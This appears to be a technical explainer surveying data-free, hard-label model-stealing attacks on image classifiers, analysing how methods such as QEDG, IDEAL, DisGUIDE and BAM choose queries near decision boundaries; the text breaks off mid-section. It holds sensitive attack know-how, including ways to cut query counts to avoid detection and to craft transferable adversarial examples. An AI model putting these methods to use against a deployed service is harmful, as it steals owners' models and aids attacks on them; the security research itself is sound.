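# Generating queries near the decision boundary for label-only model stealing

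## Copying a classifier from its labels

Model stealing, or model extraction, means training a copy of a machine-learning model from the answers the original gives to inputs the attacker chooses. The attacker never sees the original's weights or training data. The number of inputs needed depends greatly on which ones the attacker sends, and since about 2020 researchers have tried to reduce it by generating synthetic images. *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) proposes one such method, Query Efficient Data Generation (QEDG), which generates images on which the copy is close to switching from one class to another. The case for using such images is that each answer from a classifier contains little information and that earlier attacks needed many queries to gather enough of it.

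### What a classifier gives away

A classifier assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of K classes. Cloud companies rent out classifiers under the name "machine learning as a service". *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which a customer sends an input over the network, typically pays per query, and receives a prediction without seeing the model's architecture or parameters. The classifier under attack is called the target model, and the attacker's copy is called the substitute model. The attacker can freely use the substitute's parameters and gradients. The substitute need not have the same architecture as the target, and it is often a smaller network.

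Inside a neural classifier the last layer produces one number per class, the raw class scores or logits. The softmax function turns the scores $a_1, \dots, a_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{a_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{a_j}}$$

Suppose a three-class model gives a picture the scores 4 for cat, 3 for dog and 0 for truck. Softmax turns these into probabilities of roughly 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. A service that returns all three probabilities gives a soft label. If it returns only "cat", it gives a hard label, and the customer cannot tell that dog came second with a probability of 0.27.

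Training adjusts the substitute's parameters until its probabilities fit the target's outputs. The usual measure of the mismatch is cross-entropy, which for a hard label $y$ is $-\ln p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the substitute gives to the target's class. If the probabilities above are the substitute's and the target returns "cat", the loss is 0.33. If the target returns "dog", the loss is 1.33 and training adjusts the substitute more. With a soft label $q$, the loss becomes $-\sum_k q_k \ln p_k$, and every class contributes to the correction.

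A hard label from a classifier with $K$ classes carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits of information, which is 3.3 bits for ten classes and 6.6 bits for a hundred. Pei and colleagues allow QEDG 30,000 queries against a ten-class image classifier, so all the labels together carry no more than 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. Most labels carry less than the maximum because the attacker can often guess them. If the substitute already predicts the target's label correctly 99 times in 100 for some kind of input, another label for that kind of input carries only about a tenth of a bit.

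A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its top class changes. On the boundary between cat and dog, the two classes tie for the highest score. The target and the substitute each have their own boundary, and an input that falls between the two boundaries, called a disputed sample, gets different classes from the two models. With a perfect copy, there would be no disputed samples, so copying a classifier from hard labels is largely a matter of locating its boundary.

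### The attack loop

Most of the attacks discussed here use a third network, the generator, which turns random noise into synthetic inputs. They then repeat four steps.

1. The attacker draws a batch of random noise vectors. In many methods the attacker also picks a pseudo-label for each vector, the class that the resulting image should have.
2. The generator turns the noise into images, after some rounds of training that adjust it toward whatever kind of image the method calls for.
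3. The attacker sends the images to the target and records its answers.
4. The attacker trains the substitute on the pairs of image and answer, and starts again with the improved substitute.

The loop stops when the query budget, the number of inputs the attacker may send, runs out.

An attacker with suitable real images could skip the generator. Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, tested how the choice of images affects the copy. Their target classified CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 95.5% accuracy. Querying it with pictures from CIFAR-100, which was drawn from the same source, produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy. The best copy reached 66.6% with photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) and 37.2% with handwritten digits (MNIST). Pure noise can work on an easy task, and it gave them a copy of a house-number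 classifier with over 84% accuracy. On CIFAR-10, however, Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, got exactly 10% from noise, which is chance level for ten classes. Someone who wants to copy a classifier of rare medical images, for example, may have neither the right pictures nor an easy task. The literature calls this setting data-free, meaning that the attacker works without the target's training data and, in stricter uses of the term, without any other real data.

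One motive for the attack is to avoid the expense of collecting data and training a model. Pei and colleagues instead assume an attacker who wants to build adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier err. These are much easier to craft with gradients, so the attacker crafts them on the copy and then tries them on the target. For this purpose, the copy should repeat the target's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so Pei and colleagues define success as giving the same output as the target, whatever the true label. A copy can also help an attacker recover private training data. Wang and Luan (2026) trace this link in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey of attacks on models and data.

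Attackers have to limit their queries because services charge for them and often cap their rate, and because a long run of unusual inputs makes the provider more likely to notice the attack. Pei and colleagues emphasize the risk of detection, while Zhang, Chen and Lyu (2022), in *IDEAL*, emphasize the cost of queries.

### Why the generator is hard to train

Early data-free attacks trained the generator to produce images on which the target and substitute disagree as much as possible. They then trained the substitute to remove the disagreement and the generator to find more. This resembles the training of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which an image generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its output from real pictures.

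The difficulty lies in the update. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which needs to know how the loss changes with each parameter. For a generator with parameters $w$ that produces an image $x$ and has the loss $\mathcal{L}$, the chain rule splits this quantity into two factors:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dw} = \frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dx} \cdot \frac{dx}{dw}$$

The second factor describes how the image changes with the generator's parameters, which the attacker can compute exactly. The first describes how the disagreement changes with the image. Disagreement depends on the target's output, so computing this factor exactly requires tracing derivatives back through the target's layers, which the attacker can't access.

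Hard labels make copying more difficult. A soft label changes slightly when a pixel changes slightly, so an attacker can estimate the slope from queries. A hard label is constant within a class's region and changes only at the boundary. A small change to an image therefore almost always returns the same label, which gives the attacker no information about the direction of the boundary.

### Estimating gradients from soft labels

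MAZE, the attack of Kariyappa and colleagues, and DFME, the attack of Truong and colleagues, both assume soft labels and estimate the missing factor by trial. The attacker queries an image, moves it a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in a random direction $u_i$, queries again, and notes how much the loss has changed. Averaging over $m$ directions gives the forward-difference estimate

$$\hat{\nabla}_x \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d\,\frac{\mathcal{L}(x+\epsilon u_i)-\mathcal{L}(x)}{\epsilon}\,u_i$$

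where $d$ is the number of values in the image. Both attacks estimate the gradient with respect to the image, which for CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values, and compute the rest of the chain exactly. Estimating the slope directly for the generator's parameters, of which there are millions, would take far more queries.

MAZE uses most of its queries to estimate gradients. Each round updates the generator once, on 128 images, with one query for each image and ten for slightly altered versions of it. The substitute then trains on five fresh batches of 128 images, at one query per image. Of the 2,048 queries in a round, 1,408 (69%) go into the gradient estimate. At the default budget of 30 million queries, the substitute for a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 89.85% accuracy, compared with the target's 92.26%.

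DFME used 20 million queries to train a copy with 88.1% accuracy, compared with the target's 95.5%. Truong and colleagues found that very rough gradient estimates are enough to train the generator. With a single random direction per image, the estimated gradient is nearly at right angles to the true one but still points uphill. When they randomly flipped its sign half the time, the copy never exceeded 20% accuracy. Using one direction instead of ten also cut the number of queries needed to reach 85% accuracy from 20 million to 10 million.

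That last result shows that gradient estimation accounts for only part of the query count. With one direction per image, 71% of DFME's queries train the substitute directly, and it still takes about seven million of those to reach 85%, so DFME would need that many even if estimating gradients took no queries. The choice of images must account for much of this number, and the later work on boundary queries addresses that choice.

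The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. The targets differed, and when Truong and colleagues rebuilt MAZE without its code, their version reached only 45.6% on CIFAR-10. They also warn that their query counts exclude tuning runs, and the result seems sensitive to tuning. Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, say both attacks use about 20 million queries, which is right for DFME but below MAZE's default.

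### Rebuilding soft labels from distances

Neither attack works as designed when the target returns only a class. *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (Wang, 2021) approximates soft labels from hard ones. Its method, ZSDB3KD, assumes that an image close to the boundary with another class should have a fairly high probability for that class. A handwritten 8 is usually nearer to the 9s than to the 1s, so its soft label should give 9 a higher probability than 1.

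To measure the distance from an image of class $m$ to class $n$, the attacker takes a second image that the target assigns to $n$ and runs a binary search along the straight line between the two, stopping at a point practically on the boundary. This is rarely the boundary point nearest the original image, so the attacker shifts it slightly in many random directions and queries the target to see which side of the boundary each shifted point falls on. Averaging the shifts, with a plus sign for those that land in $n$ and a minus sign for the rest, gives an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attacker takes a small step in that direction and searches back toward the original image to find a closer boundary point. Repeating this gives an estimate $r_n$ of the shortest distance to class $n$.

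Wang then converts the distances into scores. Each rival class gets $1/r_n$, and the image's own class gets the sum of these reciprocals. Wang divides every score by the square of that sum, so that an image far from all boundaries gets a more concentrated label. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. In tests where the training images were available, a small network trained on these labels reached 78.30% on CIFAR-10, against 77.81% for the same network trained on the target's real probabilities.

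Without training images, Wang starts from noise and pushes each sample away from the boundary, reasoning that a trained classifier keeps its training images farther from the boundary than random noise. QEDG does the opposite. ZSDB3KD uses the boundary for measurement and trains on samples far from it, so the queries that land on the boundary serve only to build labels for other images.

Rebuilding soft labels takes a very large number of queries. Zhang and colleagues estimate about 1,000 for one MNIST image. Wang's data-free experiments allowed 5,000 queries per label and used 8,000 samples per class, which for ten classes comes to 400 million queries, not counting those used to shape the samples. Sanyal and colleagues give a total of 4 billion on CIFAR-10, where the copy reached 59.46% accuracy, compared with the target's 79.30%.

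Zhang and colleagues also ran several older methods on much smaller budgets: 25,000 queries for MNIST, 250,000 for CIFAR-10 and 2 million for CIFAR-100. One of these methods was CMI, which is meant for a model's owner, who can compute gradients through the model. They tested CMI with both soft and hard labels.

| Method | Gradients through the target | Answers | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
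| CMI | yes | soft | 98.20% | 92.22% | 74.47% |
| CMI, adapted | yes | hard | 86.53% | 76.17% | 63.45% |
| DFME | no | soft | 68.26% | 51.28% | 39.12% |
| ZSDB3KD | no | hard | 37.33% | 32.18% | 14.28% |

CMI scores 11 to 16 percentage points lower with hard labels than with soft labels. When both methods get soft labels, the gap between CMI and DFME is 30 to 41 points. The methods differ in other ways too, so the second gap only roughly measures the effect of missing gradients, but it suggests that on a small budget missing gradients hurt more than missing probabilities.

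### Borrowing the substitute's gradients

The attacker owns the substitute, which resembles the target, and can compute exact gradients through it. Sanyal and colleagues based their attack, DFMS-HL, on this, and Zhang and colleagues did the same in IDEAL. Both attacks use the substitute in place of the target while training the generator. Backpropagation through the substitute gives the factor $d\mathcal{L}/dx$ without any queries. The target's hard labels don't matter at this stage because the attacker can see all of the substitute's probabilities.

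The generator's goal has to change as well. The attacker can't compute disagreement with the target without querying it, so the new losses use only quantities that the attacker can compute alone. *IDEAL* uses two losses. One is the cross-entropy between the substitute's prediction for an image and the pseudo-label, which favours images that the substitute places confidently in the requested class. The other rewards batches whose predictions spread evenly over the classes. The attacker sends each image to the target once, after the generator has finished training for the round. DFMS-HL has a similar term for class balance and adds a GAN-style loss that keeps the images close to a set of unrelated pictures, or to random shapes drawn on coloured backgrounds. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) argues that even the drawn shapes break the strict data-free condition.

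DFMS-HL used 8 million queries on CIFAR-10, one five-hundredth of the number its paper gives for ZSDB3KD. Zhang and colleagues report that IDEAL beat DFME by 5.83% on CIFAR-10 with a fiftieth of DFME's query budget. According to *CaBaGe* (2024), a later attack called DisGUIDE compares the predictions of several substitute models and trains the generator on the difference between them.

An untrained substitute may have no useful information to pass to the generator. According to earlier work cited by Truong and colleagues on distillation, the training of a small network on a larger one's outputs, this makes the target's gradients indispensable at the start. DFMS-HL avoids the problem by using 50,000 queries to train a first version of the substitute before fine-tuning the generator. IDEAL trains its generator on the substitute from the first round, and its results suggest that the target's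 gradients are not indispensable.

Even when the substitute is fairly good, its gradients reflect how it separates the classes, and a generator trained on them for too long will overfit to the substitute. Zhang and colleagues limited the number of training steps per round to reduce this problem. Pei and colleagues regard it as a fault in the generator's goal. If the substitute classifies an image with great confidence, the target is likely to assign the same class, so the loss is close to zero and the query barely changes the substitute. QEDG keeps the pseudo-labels and the substitute's gradients, which require no queries to the target, but adds a loss that favours images that the substitute classifies with low confidence.

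## Bringing queries close to the boundary

QEDG's method of generating images responds to a criticism of IDEAL's method. IDEAL trains its generator to lower the cross-entropy $-\ln s_y$, where $s_y$ is the substitute's probability for the pseudo-label $y$. With ten classes, this loss is 2.30 when all classes are equally likely, 0.69 when $s_y = 0.5$, and 0.01 when $s_y = 0.99$. It reaches zero only when $s_y = 1$, so longer training produces images that the substitute classifies with increasing confidence.

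IDEAL depends heavily on this loss. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, the substitute's accuracy fell from 68.82% to 10.68% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.32% to 15.21% on MNIST. The generator was then trained only on the class-balance loss. It can minimize that loss by producing images to which the substitute assigns equal probability for every class, and it may have done so.

Too much confidence also harmed the copies. IDEAL starts each round with a fresh generator and trains it for only five steps by default. Zhang and colleagues got worse copies when they trained it for far fewer or far more steps.

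### Disputed samples

Pei and colleagues object that the substitute learns little from confidently classified images. Training with cross-entropy pushes each class's raw score by the difference between the substitute's probability and the label, which is 1 for the class the target returns and 0 for the rest. Suppose the substitute gives an image a probability of 0.99 for cat. If the target returns "cat", the push on the cat score is only 0.01, but if it returns "dog", the push on the dog score is at least 0.99.

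Pei and colleagues therefore want as many queries as possible to be disputed samples, for which the substitute $S$ and the target $T$ give different answers, $S(x) \neq T(x)$. The attacker can't check this in advance, since checking requires the target's answer, so QEDG looks for images near the substitute's own boundary. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A label changes the substitute most when it contradicts the substitute's prediction.
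2. The two models contradict each other in the areas between their boundaries.
3. The two boundaries lie close together, because the substitute already resembles the target.
4. Images near the substitute's boundary are therefore disputed more often than other images.

A query near the decision boundary helps train the substitute even when the two models agree on its label. If the substitute splits an image evenly between cat and dog, the cross-entropy gradient on each of those two logits has magnitude 0.5, whichever of the two labels the target returns. Counting only the queries on which the models disagree therefore understates the value of querying near the boundary.

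Sampling close to the substitute's boundary can make it much more likely that a query finds a disagreement with the target. Suppose each input is a single number from 0 to 10, and the target returns "cat" below 4 and "dog" above it, while the substitute switches at 4.1. The models disagree only between 4 and 4.1, so a number drawn at random from the whole range has a 1% chance of landing where they disagree. A number drawn from within 0.05 of the substitute's boundary has a 50% chance, because the models disagree just below 4.1 and agree just above it.

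Now suppose that the target also returns "cat" between 8 and 9, but the substitute confidently predicts "dog" there, far from its only boundary. Queries around 4.1 will correct the small error at 4 but then reveal no more disagreements, although the models still disagree on a tenth of all inputs. Queries from where the substitute predicts "dog" with high confidence work better here. If the attacker draws numbers evenly from 5 to 10, one in five lands in the missed region. Training on those answers can give the substitute a boundary around the region, and queries near that boundary can then refine it.

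Whether the method works therefore depends on how much the substitute has already learned. At the start, closeness hardly matters, because an untrained ten-class substitute disagrees with the target on about nine images in ten, wherever they lie. Later, closeness helps if the remaining errors lie along the substitute's boundary. That is doubtful on CIFAR-10, where QEDG's substitute ends with an accuracy of 43.86%. A substitute that misclassifies more than half of the test images probably makes many of its errors far from its boundary.

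Researchers who run the target themselves can test the reasoning directly. *SCME* (2023), which presents another data-free attack, measures how close queries are to the target's boundary. For each query, it subtracts the target's second-highest probability from its highest, then adds up the differences over a batch. A low total means the queries lie near the boundary. Counting disputed samples would be even simpler, since QEDG already compares the two models' labels for every query. Pei and colleagues attribute QEDG's higher accuracy to a larger share of disputed samples, but accuracy is only indirect evidence of this, because QEDG also gets additional training images from answers it has already received.

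### The harmony loss

To bring images close to the substitute's boundary, QEDG trains the generator to make the substitute's class scores as equal as possible. The harmony loss is the variance of the $K$ scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ for an image, averaged over all the images:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathrm{Var}(s(x)), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k - \bar{s})^2$$

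Pei and colleagues call the scores a confidence vector and don't specify whether they are softmax probabilities or raw scores. If they are softmax probabilities, as the name suggests, they add up to 1 and their mean $\bar{s}$ is $1/K$. Expanding the square then gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \frac{1}{K}\left(\sum_{k} s_k^2 - \frac{2}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\right) = \frac{1}{K}\left(\sum_{k} s_k^2 - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

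The loss thus depends only on the sum of the squared probabilities. For ten classes, it takes these values, shown next to the lead of the top class over the runner-up:

| Substitute's prediction | Variance | Lead of the top class |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for one class | 0.09 | 1 |
| 0.5 each for two classes | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1/3 each for three classes | 0.023 | 0 |
| 0.5 for one class, 0.056 for each of the others | 0.018 | 0.44 |
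| 0.1 for every class | 0 | 0 |

The variance loss measures how unsure the substitute is, which is only loosely related to how close an image lies to a boundary. An image on the boundary between two classes still has nearly half the maximum loss. The loss reaches zero only where all ten classes tie, so a generator trained on it alone would move its images along the two-class boundary toward places where more classes meet. An image with a probability of 0.5 for one class and the rest spread over the other nine also has a lower loss than a two-class tie, even though its top class is clearly ahead.

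Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the harmony loss alone leads images to the junction of the classes, so they add the diversity loss to spread the images out from there. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the harmony loss alone gave the lowest accuracy of any combination of QEDG's parts, 23.1%.

The poor result suggests that a large share of disputed samples is not enough to make a good set of queries. Such samples should be very common at the junction, where the ten scores are nearly equal and tiny differences decide the substitute's top class. If the target's answer is unrelated to those differences, the two models' labels will differ nine times in ten, compared with five in ten near a boundary between two classes.

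Images at the junction of all ten CIFAR-10 classes can still differ widely, because a ten-way tie puts only nine conditions on 3,072 pixel values. Their weakness as queries more likely comes from resembling nothing the target was built to classify than from a lack of variety. Real photographs tend to be hard to classify because two or three classes look alike, and labels from the junction of all ten provide little information about where the boundary between cat and dog runs.

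### Balancing harmony against confidence

QEDG doesn't use the harmony loss alone. It keeps IDEAL's cross-entropy with the pseudo-label and adds the other losses to it:

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}} + a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harm}} + b\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}}$ is the cross-entropy and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}$ is the diversity loss. Pei and colleagues chose the weights so that the three terms would have similar magnitudes, and settled on $a = 5$ and $b = 0.7$ after tests on MNIST.

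Cross-entropy falls as the substitute becomes more confident, and the harmony loss rises. To see where they balance, let $p$ be the probability of the pseudo-label and assume again that the scores are softmax probabilities. For any given $p$, the variance is lowest when the other $K-1$ classes share the remainder equally. It then simplifies to $(p - 1/K)^2/(K-1)$, and the two losses together come to

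$$f(p) = -\ln p + \frac{a}{K-1}\left(p - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2$$

The slope of this function is

$$f'(p) = -\frac{1}{p} + \frac{2a}{K-1}\left(p - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

and at $p = 1$ it equals

$$f'(1) = -1 + \frac{2a}{K}$$

As long as this slope is negative or zero, the total keeps falling until the prediction is certain. The minimum moves to a lower confidence only when $a$ exceeds $K/2$. For ten classes this threshold is 5, which equals the weight in the paper, so the certain prediction still has the lowest total, 0.45. Spreading the remaining probability differently doesn't change the threshold. The slope at certainty is the same even if all of it goes to a single other class.

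On this reading, the losses meant to bring images to the boundary have their lowest total for images far from it. The harmony loss still slows the generator down as the substitute becomes more confident. At $p = 0.5$, cross-entropy alone pushes the pseudo-label's raw score up with a strength of 0.5, and the harmony loss reduces that to 0.39. At $p = 0.9$, it reduces the push from 0.1 to 0.02, and at $p = 0.99$ from 0.01 to 0.0002. Raising the probability from 0.9 to 1 lowers the total loss by only 0.011, compared with 0.105 for cross-entropy alone.

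A generator that trains for only a few steps may therefore stop while many of its images are still at moderate confidence. The diversity loss may also keep some of them away from the boundary. How close the queries come to the boundary then depends on the number of steps and the learning rate at least as much as on the minimum of the loss. This would also make QEDG's generator more similar to IDEAL's than one would expect from their loss functions, since IDEAL stops after five steps.

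Increasing the weight moves the minimum toward a tie of all ten classes, and no weight puts it at a boundary between two classes. At $a = 6$, the pseudo-label's probability at the minimum is 0.92. It falls to 0.5 at $a = 22.5$, but each of the other nine classes then has a probability of 0.056, so the pseudo-label still leads by a wide margin.

The threshold also grows with the number of classes, and for CIFAR-100 it is 50. If QEDG used a weight of 5 there too, the harmony loss would cancel only a tenth of the slope at certainty.

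If $s$ stands for raw scores instead, the variance has no upper limit. When the pseudo-label's raw score is $g$ higher than the other nine, which are equal, the variance is $0.09\,g^2$, so the penalty keeps growing as confidence rises. At a weight of 5, the two losses are jointly lowest at $g = 0.88$, where the pseudo-label has a probability of 0.21 and each of the other classes 0.09. The generator would then produce images close to a ten-way tie. Reproducing QEDG therefore requires knowing which kind of score goes into the variance, because the same weight leads to images classified with near certainty in one case and to near-ties in the other.

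### Moving finished images to the boundary

*Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) separates the two jobs that QEDG gives to its generator. The paper's attack, DFHL-RS, first generates images that the substitute assigns to the requested classes, then shifts the finished images toward the substitute's boundary. Unlike in QEDG, the target is a classifier trained to withstand adversarial examples, and the attacker wants to copy this robustness as well as the accuracy.

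On CIFAR-10, the generator trains on cross-entropy for ten steps per round, with softened pseudo-labels to keep it from overfitting to the substitute. With a softening factor of 0.2 and the usual formula, the requested class gets a label of 0.82 and each of the others 0.02, so the loss is lowest when the substitute assigns the requested class a probability of 0.82. The harmony loss would need a weight of about 7.6 to have its minimum at the same probability.

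To shift an image, DFHL-RS uses the entropy of the substitute's prediction, $H(s) = -\sum_k s_k \ln s_k$. Entropy is zero for a certain prediction, 0.69 for a two-class tie and 2.30 for a ten-way tie. Each step changes the image in the direction that raises it:

$$x^{t+1} = x^t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x} H(S(x^t))\big)$$

The sign function reduces the gradient to a plus or a minus for each pixel value, so every value moves by the same amount $\eta$. Yuan and colleagues take ten steps of 0.03, which can change a pixel value by up to 0.3. The adversarial examples in their main tests of the substitute's robustness change it by at most 8/255, or about 0.03. The steps require no queries because the substitute supplies the gradient. Yuan and colleagues call the resulting images high-entropy examples, query the target with them and train the substitute on the answers.

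Yuan and colleagues developed high-entropy examples to replace "uncertain examples", an earlier technique that moves an image toward equal probabilities for all classes and limits how far each pixel may change. In an experiment with two-dimensional data and four classes, uncertain examples gathered where all the classes meet, while high-entropy examples lined up along the boundaries. They argue that forcing all probabilities to be equal is too rigid, whereas the entropy objective lets an image end up between a few similar classes.

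The formulas in the paper don't support this explanation. Uncertain examples minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, from the prediction $s$ to a uniform distribution. As Yuan and colleagues write it, this equals

$$\sum_{k} s_k \ln\frac{s_k}{1/K} = \ln K - H(s)$$

Since $\ln K$ is constant, lowering the divergence is the same as raising the entropy, and both rules take identical steps except where the pixel limit interferes. The objectives differ if the two distributions in the divergence are swapped. The divergence then grows without bound as any class's probability approaches zero, which pushes images toward the junction more strongly. The code may have used that version. Even so, entropy is also highest at the ten-way tie. High-entropy examples probably line up along the boundary because they start in different places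 and stop after a limited number of steps.

A comparison on CIFAR-10 can separate the effect of the objective from that of the pixel limit. The attacker started from half of the CIFAR-100 test images and trained a small network, MobileNetV2, as the copy. Clean accuracy is the copy's accuracy on ordinary test images, and robust accuracy is its accuracy on adversarial examples.

| How the attacker uses the images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
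|---|---|---|
| Queries the original images, then trains the copy against adversarial examples | 34.42% | 22.64% |
| Queries adversarial examples | 35.46% | 21.00% |
| Queries uncertain examples | 48.84% | 14.86% |
| Queries high-entropy examples | 50.12% | 18.98% |
| The same, with the objective of uncertain examples | 48.26% | 18.26% |
| The same, with a limit on pixel changes | 48.86% | 15.90% |

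Switching to the objective of uncertain examples lowers robust accuracy by 0.7 points, while restoring the pixel limit lowers it by 3.1. Most of the gain in robustness over uncertain examples therefore comes from letting the images move farther.

DFHL-RS used high-entropy examples and no real images to copy a robust CIFAR-10 classifier. The copy had 77.86% clean accuracy, compared with the target's 82.57%. Replacing the high-entropy examples with uncertain examples gave 74.24%, and adversarial examples gave 67.78%. The gap between high-entropy and uncertain examples was larger on CIFAR-100, at 51.94% versus 39.25%. These experiments support high-entropy examples over other ways of altering images. But they lack a basic control in which the attacker queries unaltered images and trains the copy in the ordinary way, so they can't show how much closeness to the boundary contributes.

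DFHL-RS also needs many queries. It uses 38.4 million on CIFAR-10, more than a thousand times QEDG's 30,000. The generator makes only 256 new images in each of 300 rounds, or 76,800 in all, but DFHL-RS stores them and repeatedly queries the target model with altered versions, for an average of 500 queries per generated image. When Yuan and colleagues halved the number of queries, clean accuracy fell by two to four points, depending on which setting they reduced.

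### Disagreement between two substitutes

Rosenthal, Enouen and colleagues (2023) look for disputed samples without using the boundary. Their attack, *DisGUIDE*, trains two substitutes on the same images and answers, starting from different random weights. If the substitutes put an image in different classes, at least one of them must disagree with the target, so the image is a disputed sample for that substitute. A single substitute's confidence cannot guarantee that an image is disputed.

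DisGUIDE trains its generator to make the two substitutes' predictions differ. For each class, it takes the standard deviation of their two probabilities, which is proportional to the difference between them. A class-balance loss keeps the images from drifting toward a few classes. The attacker can compute all of this without querying the target. Both substitutes learn from the same answers, so the second one adds computing time but no queries.

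The guarantee applies only when the substitutes' top classes differ. If two substitutes give cat probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the difference is positive, but both predict cat, and the target may well agree with them. The difference is largest when each substitute is certain of a different class, so the generator still trains toward images to which the guarantee applies.

This loss doesn't lead to the junction of all classes, because the difference is zero when both substitutes give every class a probability of 0.1. It is also zero when both split an image evenly between cat and dog. The difference is large where the target's answers so far allow more than one boundary. In the example with numbers from 0 to 10, suppose the target has returned "cat" at 3.9 and "dog" at 4.3. Two substitutes trained on these answers may put their boundaries at 4.0 and 4.2, and they then give different classes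 to every number in between. They may also disagree far from any known boundary, where the attacker has sent few queries.

The region between 8 and 9 is still a problem if neither substitute has learned it, because two models that give "dog" the same high probability don't disagree. Rosenthal and colleagues note that the substitutes could in theory come to agree completely on wrong predictions, which would leave the generator with nothing to learn from. This didn't happen in their experiments, and they suggest restarting with new random weights if it does. A second substitute still improves the odds, since only one of the two has to learn the region for the generator to find it.

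With hard labels and 8 million queries on CIFAR-10, DisGUIDE reached 87.93% accuracy (95% confidence interval ±1.74 points), compared with 84.51% for DFMS-HL. On CIFAR-100, with 10 million queries, it reached 62.04%, compared with 43.56%. It matched DFMS-HL's accuracy with about half as many queries on CIFAR-10 and 61% fewer on CIFAR-100. Rosenthal and colleagues cite a price of up to $100,000 for 20 million queries. At that price, the 4 million queries DisGUIDE needed to match DFMS-HL on CIFAR-10 would still cost up to $20,000.

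The whole difference can't be attributed to the disagreement loss, because DisGUIDE also averages both substitutes in its final model, trains repeatedly on stored answers, and turns an eighth of the generated images grey. Without the grey images, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.54% (±2.47 points), which is not clearly better than DFMS-HL. The 18-point gain on CIFAR-100 is too large to attribute to chance, although averaging and stored answers may account for part of it.

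*Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) later found that the substitute's accuracy is less steady in DisGUIDE than the final figures suggest. The paper divided the query budget into quarters and measured the mean and spread of accuracy in each. Accuracy was much less stable in DisGUIDE than in the paper's own attack. An attacker without real data has no test set to detect a drop in accuracy, and so can't choose a good moment to stop.

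### Searching with the target's own probabilities

All of these methods rely on substitutes to find the boundary, and all can miss what the substitutes have missed. Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024), in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, search for the target's boundary directly. Their attack, BAM, needs no generator and trains the substitute only once, at the end. It starts with a population of random noise images and repeats these steps:

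1. The attacker queries the target with the whole population and records the probabilities.
2. The attacker keeps the images for which the target's highest probability is lowest.
3. The attacker adds random noise to copies of these images until the population is back to its original size.

This is an evolutionary search, which improves a population by selection and random mutation instead of following a gradient. For CIFAR-10, Biton Dor and Mirsky used 20,000 images per generation, kept 6,000 and ran the search for 30 generations, which comes to 600,000 queries. The attacker trains the substitute on every queried image, including those that the selection discarded.

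The search drifts toward the junction of the classes, much as training with the harmony loss does. The target's highest probability is 0.5 on a two-class boundary, 0.33 where three classes tie and 0.1 where all ten do, so selection keeps favouring ties among more classes. Biton Dor and Mirsky observed this drift and consider it an advantage because the population moves along the boundaries on its way. The drift may do less harm here than in QEDG because images from earlier generations stay in the training set, whereas a generator that has reached the junction produces only junction images from then on.

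Biton Dor and Mirsky report that BAM used 10 to 600 times fewer queries than four earlier attacks and produced copies that were 4 to 16% more accurate. Adversarial examples crafted on the copies fooled the target 82% of the time on average, compared with 60% for the best earlier attack. The copies' accuracy is surprising because BAM's queries are all altered noise, and Kariyappa and colleagues got only a chance-level copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier by querying noise. The targets were different, but the contrast suggests that the choice of noise images matters a great deal and that choosing them by low confidence is useful.

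BAM can't work in this form against a target that returns only a class, because its selection step ranks images by the target's highest probability. All four attacks in the comparison also used soft labels. An attacker with only hard labels could rank the images by the substitute's probabilities instead, but the search would then follow the substitute's boundary, as QEDG does, and could miss the same regions.

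## Spreading queries along the boundary

A thousand queries at one spot on the boundary reveal little more than a handful would, so the queries also need to differ from one another. Researchers use the word "diversity" for at least three properties of a set of queries. Class balance means every class gets about the same number of images. Variety means the images differ from each other. Coverage means the queries are spread about evenly over the whole boundary.

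A set of queries can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose each input is a point in a 10-by-10 square, and the target returns "dog" inside a circle of radius 0.5 and "cat" everywhere else. The circle is the decision boundary.

- **Balance alone:** An attacker sends one point just inside the circle 500 times and its neighbour just outside 500 times. The classes balance perfectly, but the answers locate the boundary at only one spot.
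- **Variety alone:** An attacker spreads 1,000 points evenly over a part of the square far from the circle. The points differ widely, but every answer is "cat" and no query comes near the boundary.
- **Coverage alone:** An attacker places a ring of points just outside the circle. The ring covers the whole boundary evenly, but every answer is "cat", and the points all lie within about 1% of the square.

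A substitute trained only on the ring could fit every answer by returning "cat" for all inputs, so the queries need class balance even when coverage is full. Variety is also an inefficient way to get coverage, since only about eight of 1,000 points spread evenly over the whole square would fall inside the circle.

### Balancing the classes

Class balance is the easiest of the three to measure. For a batch of $N$ images, let $s_k(x_i)$ be the substitute's probability for class $k$ on image $x_i$. DFMS-HL averages these probabilities over the batch and computes the negative entropy of the average:

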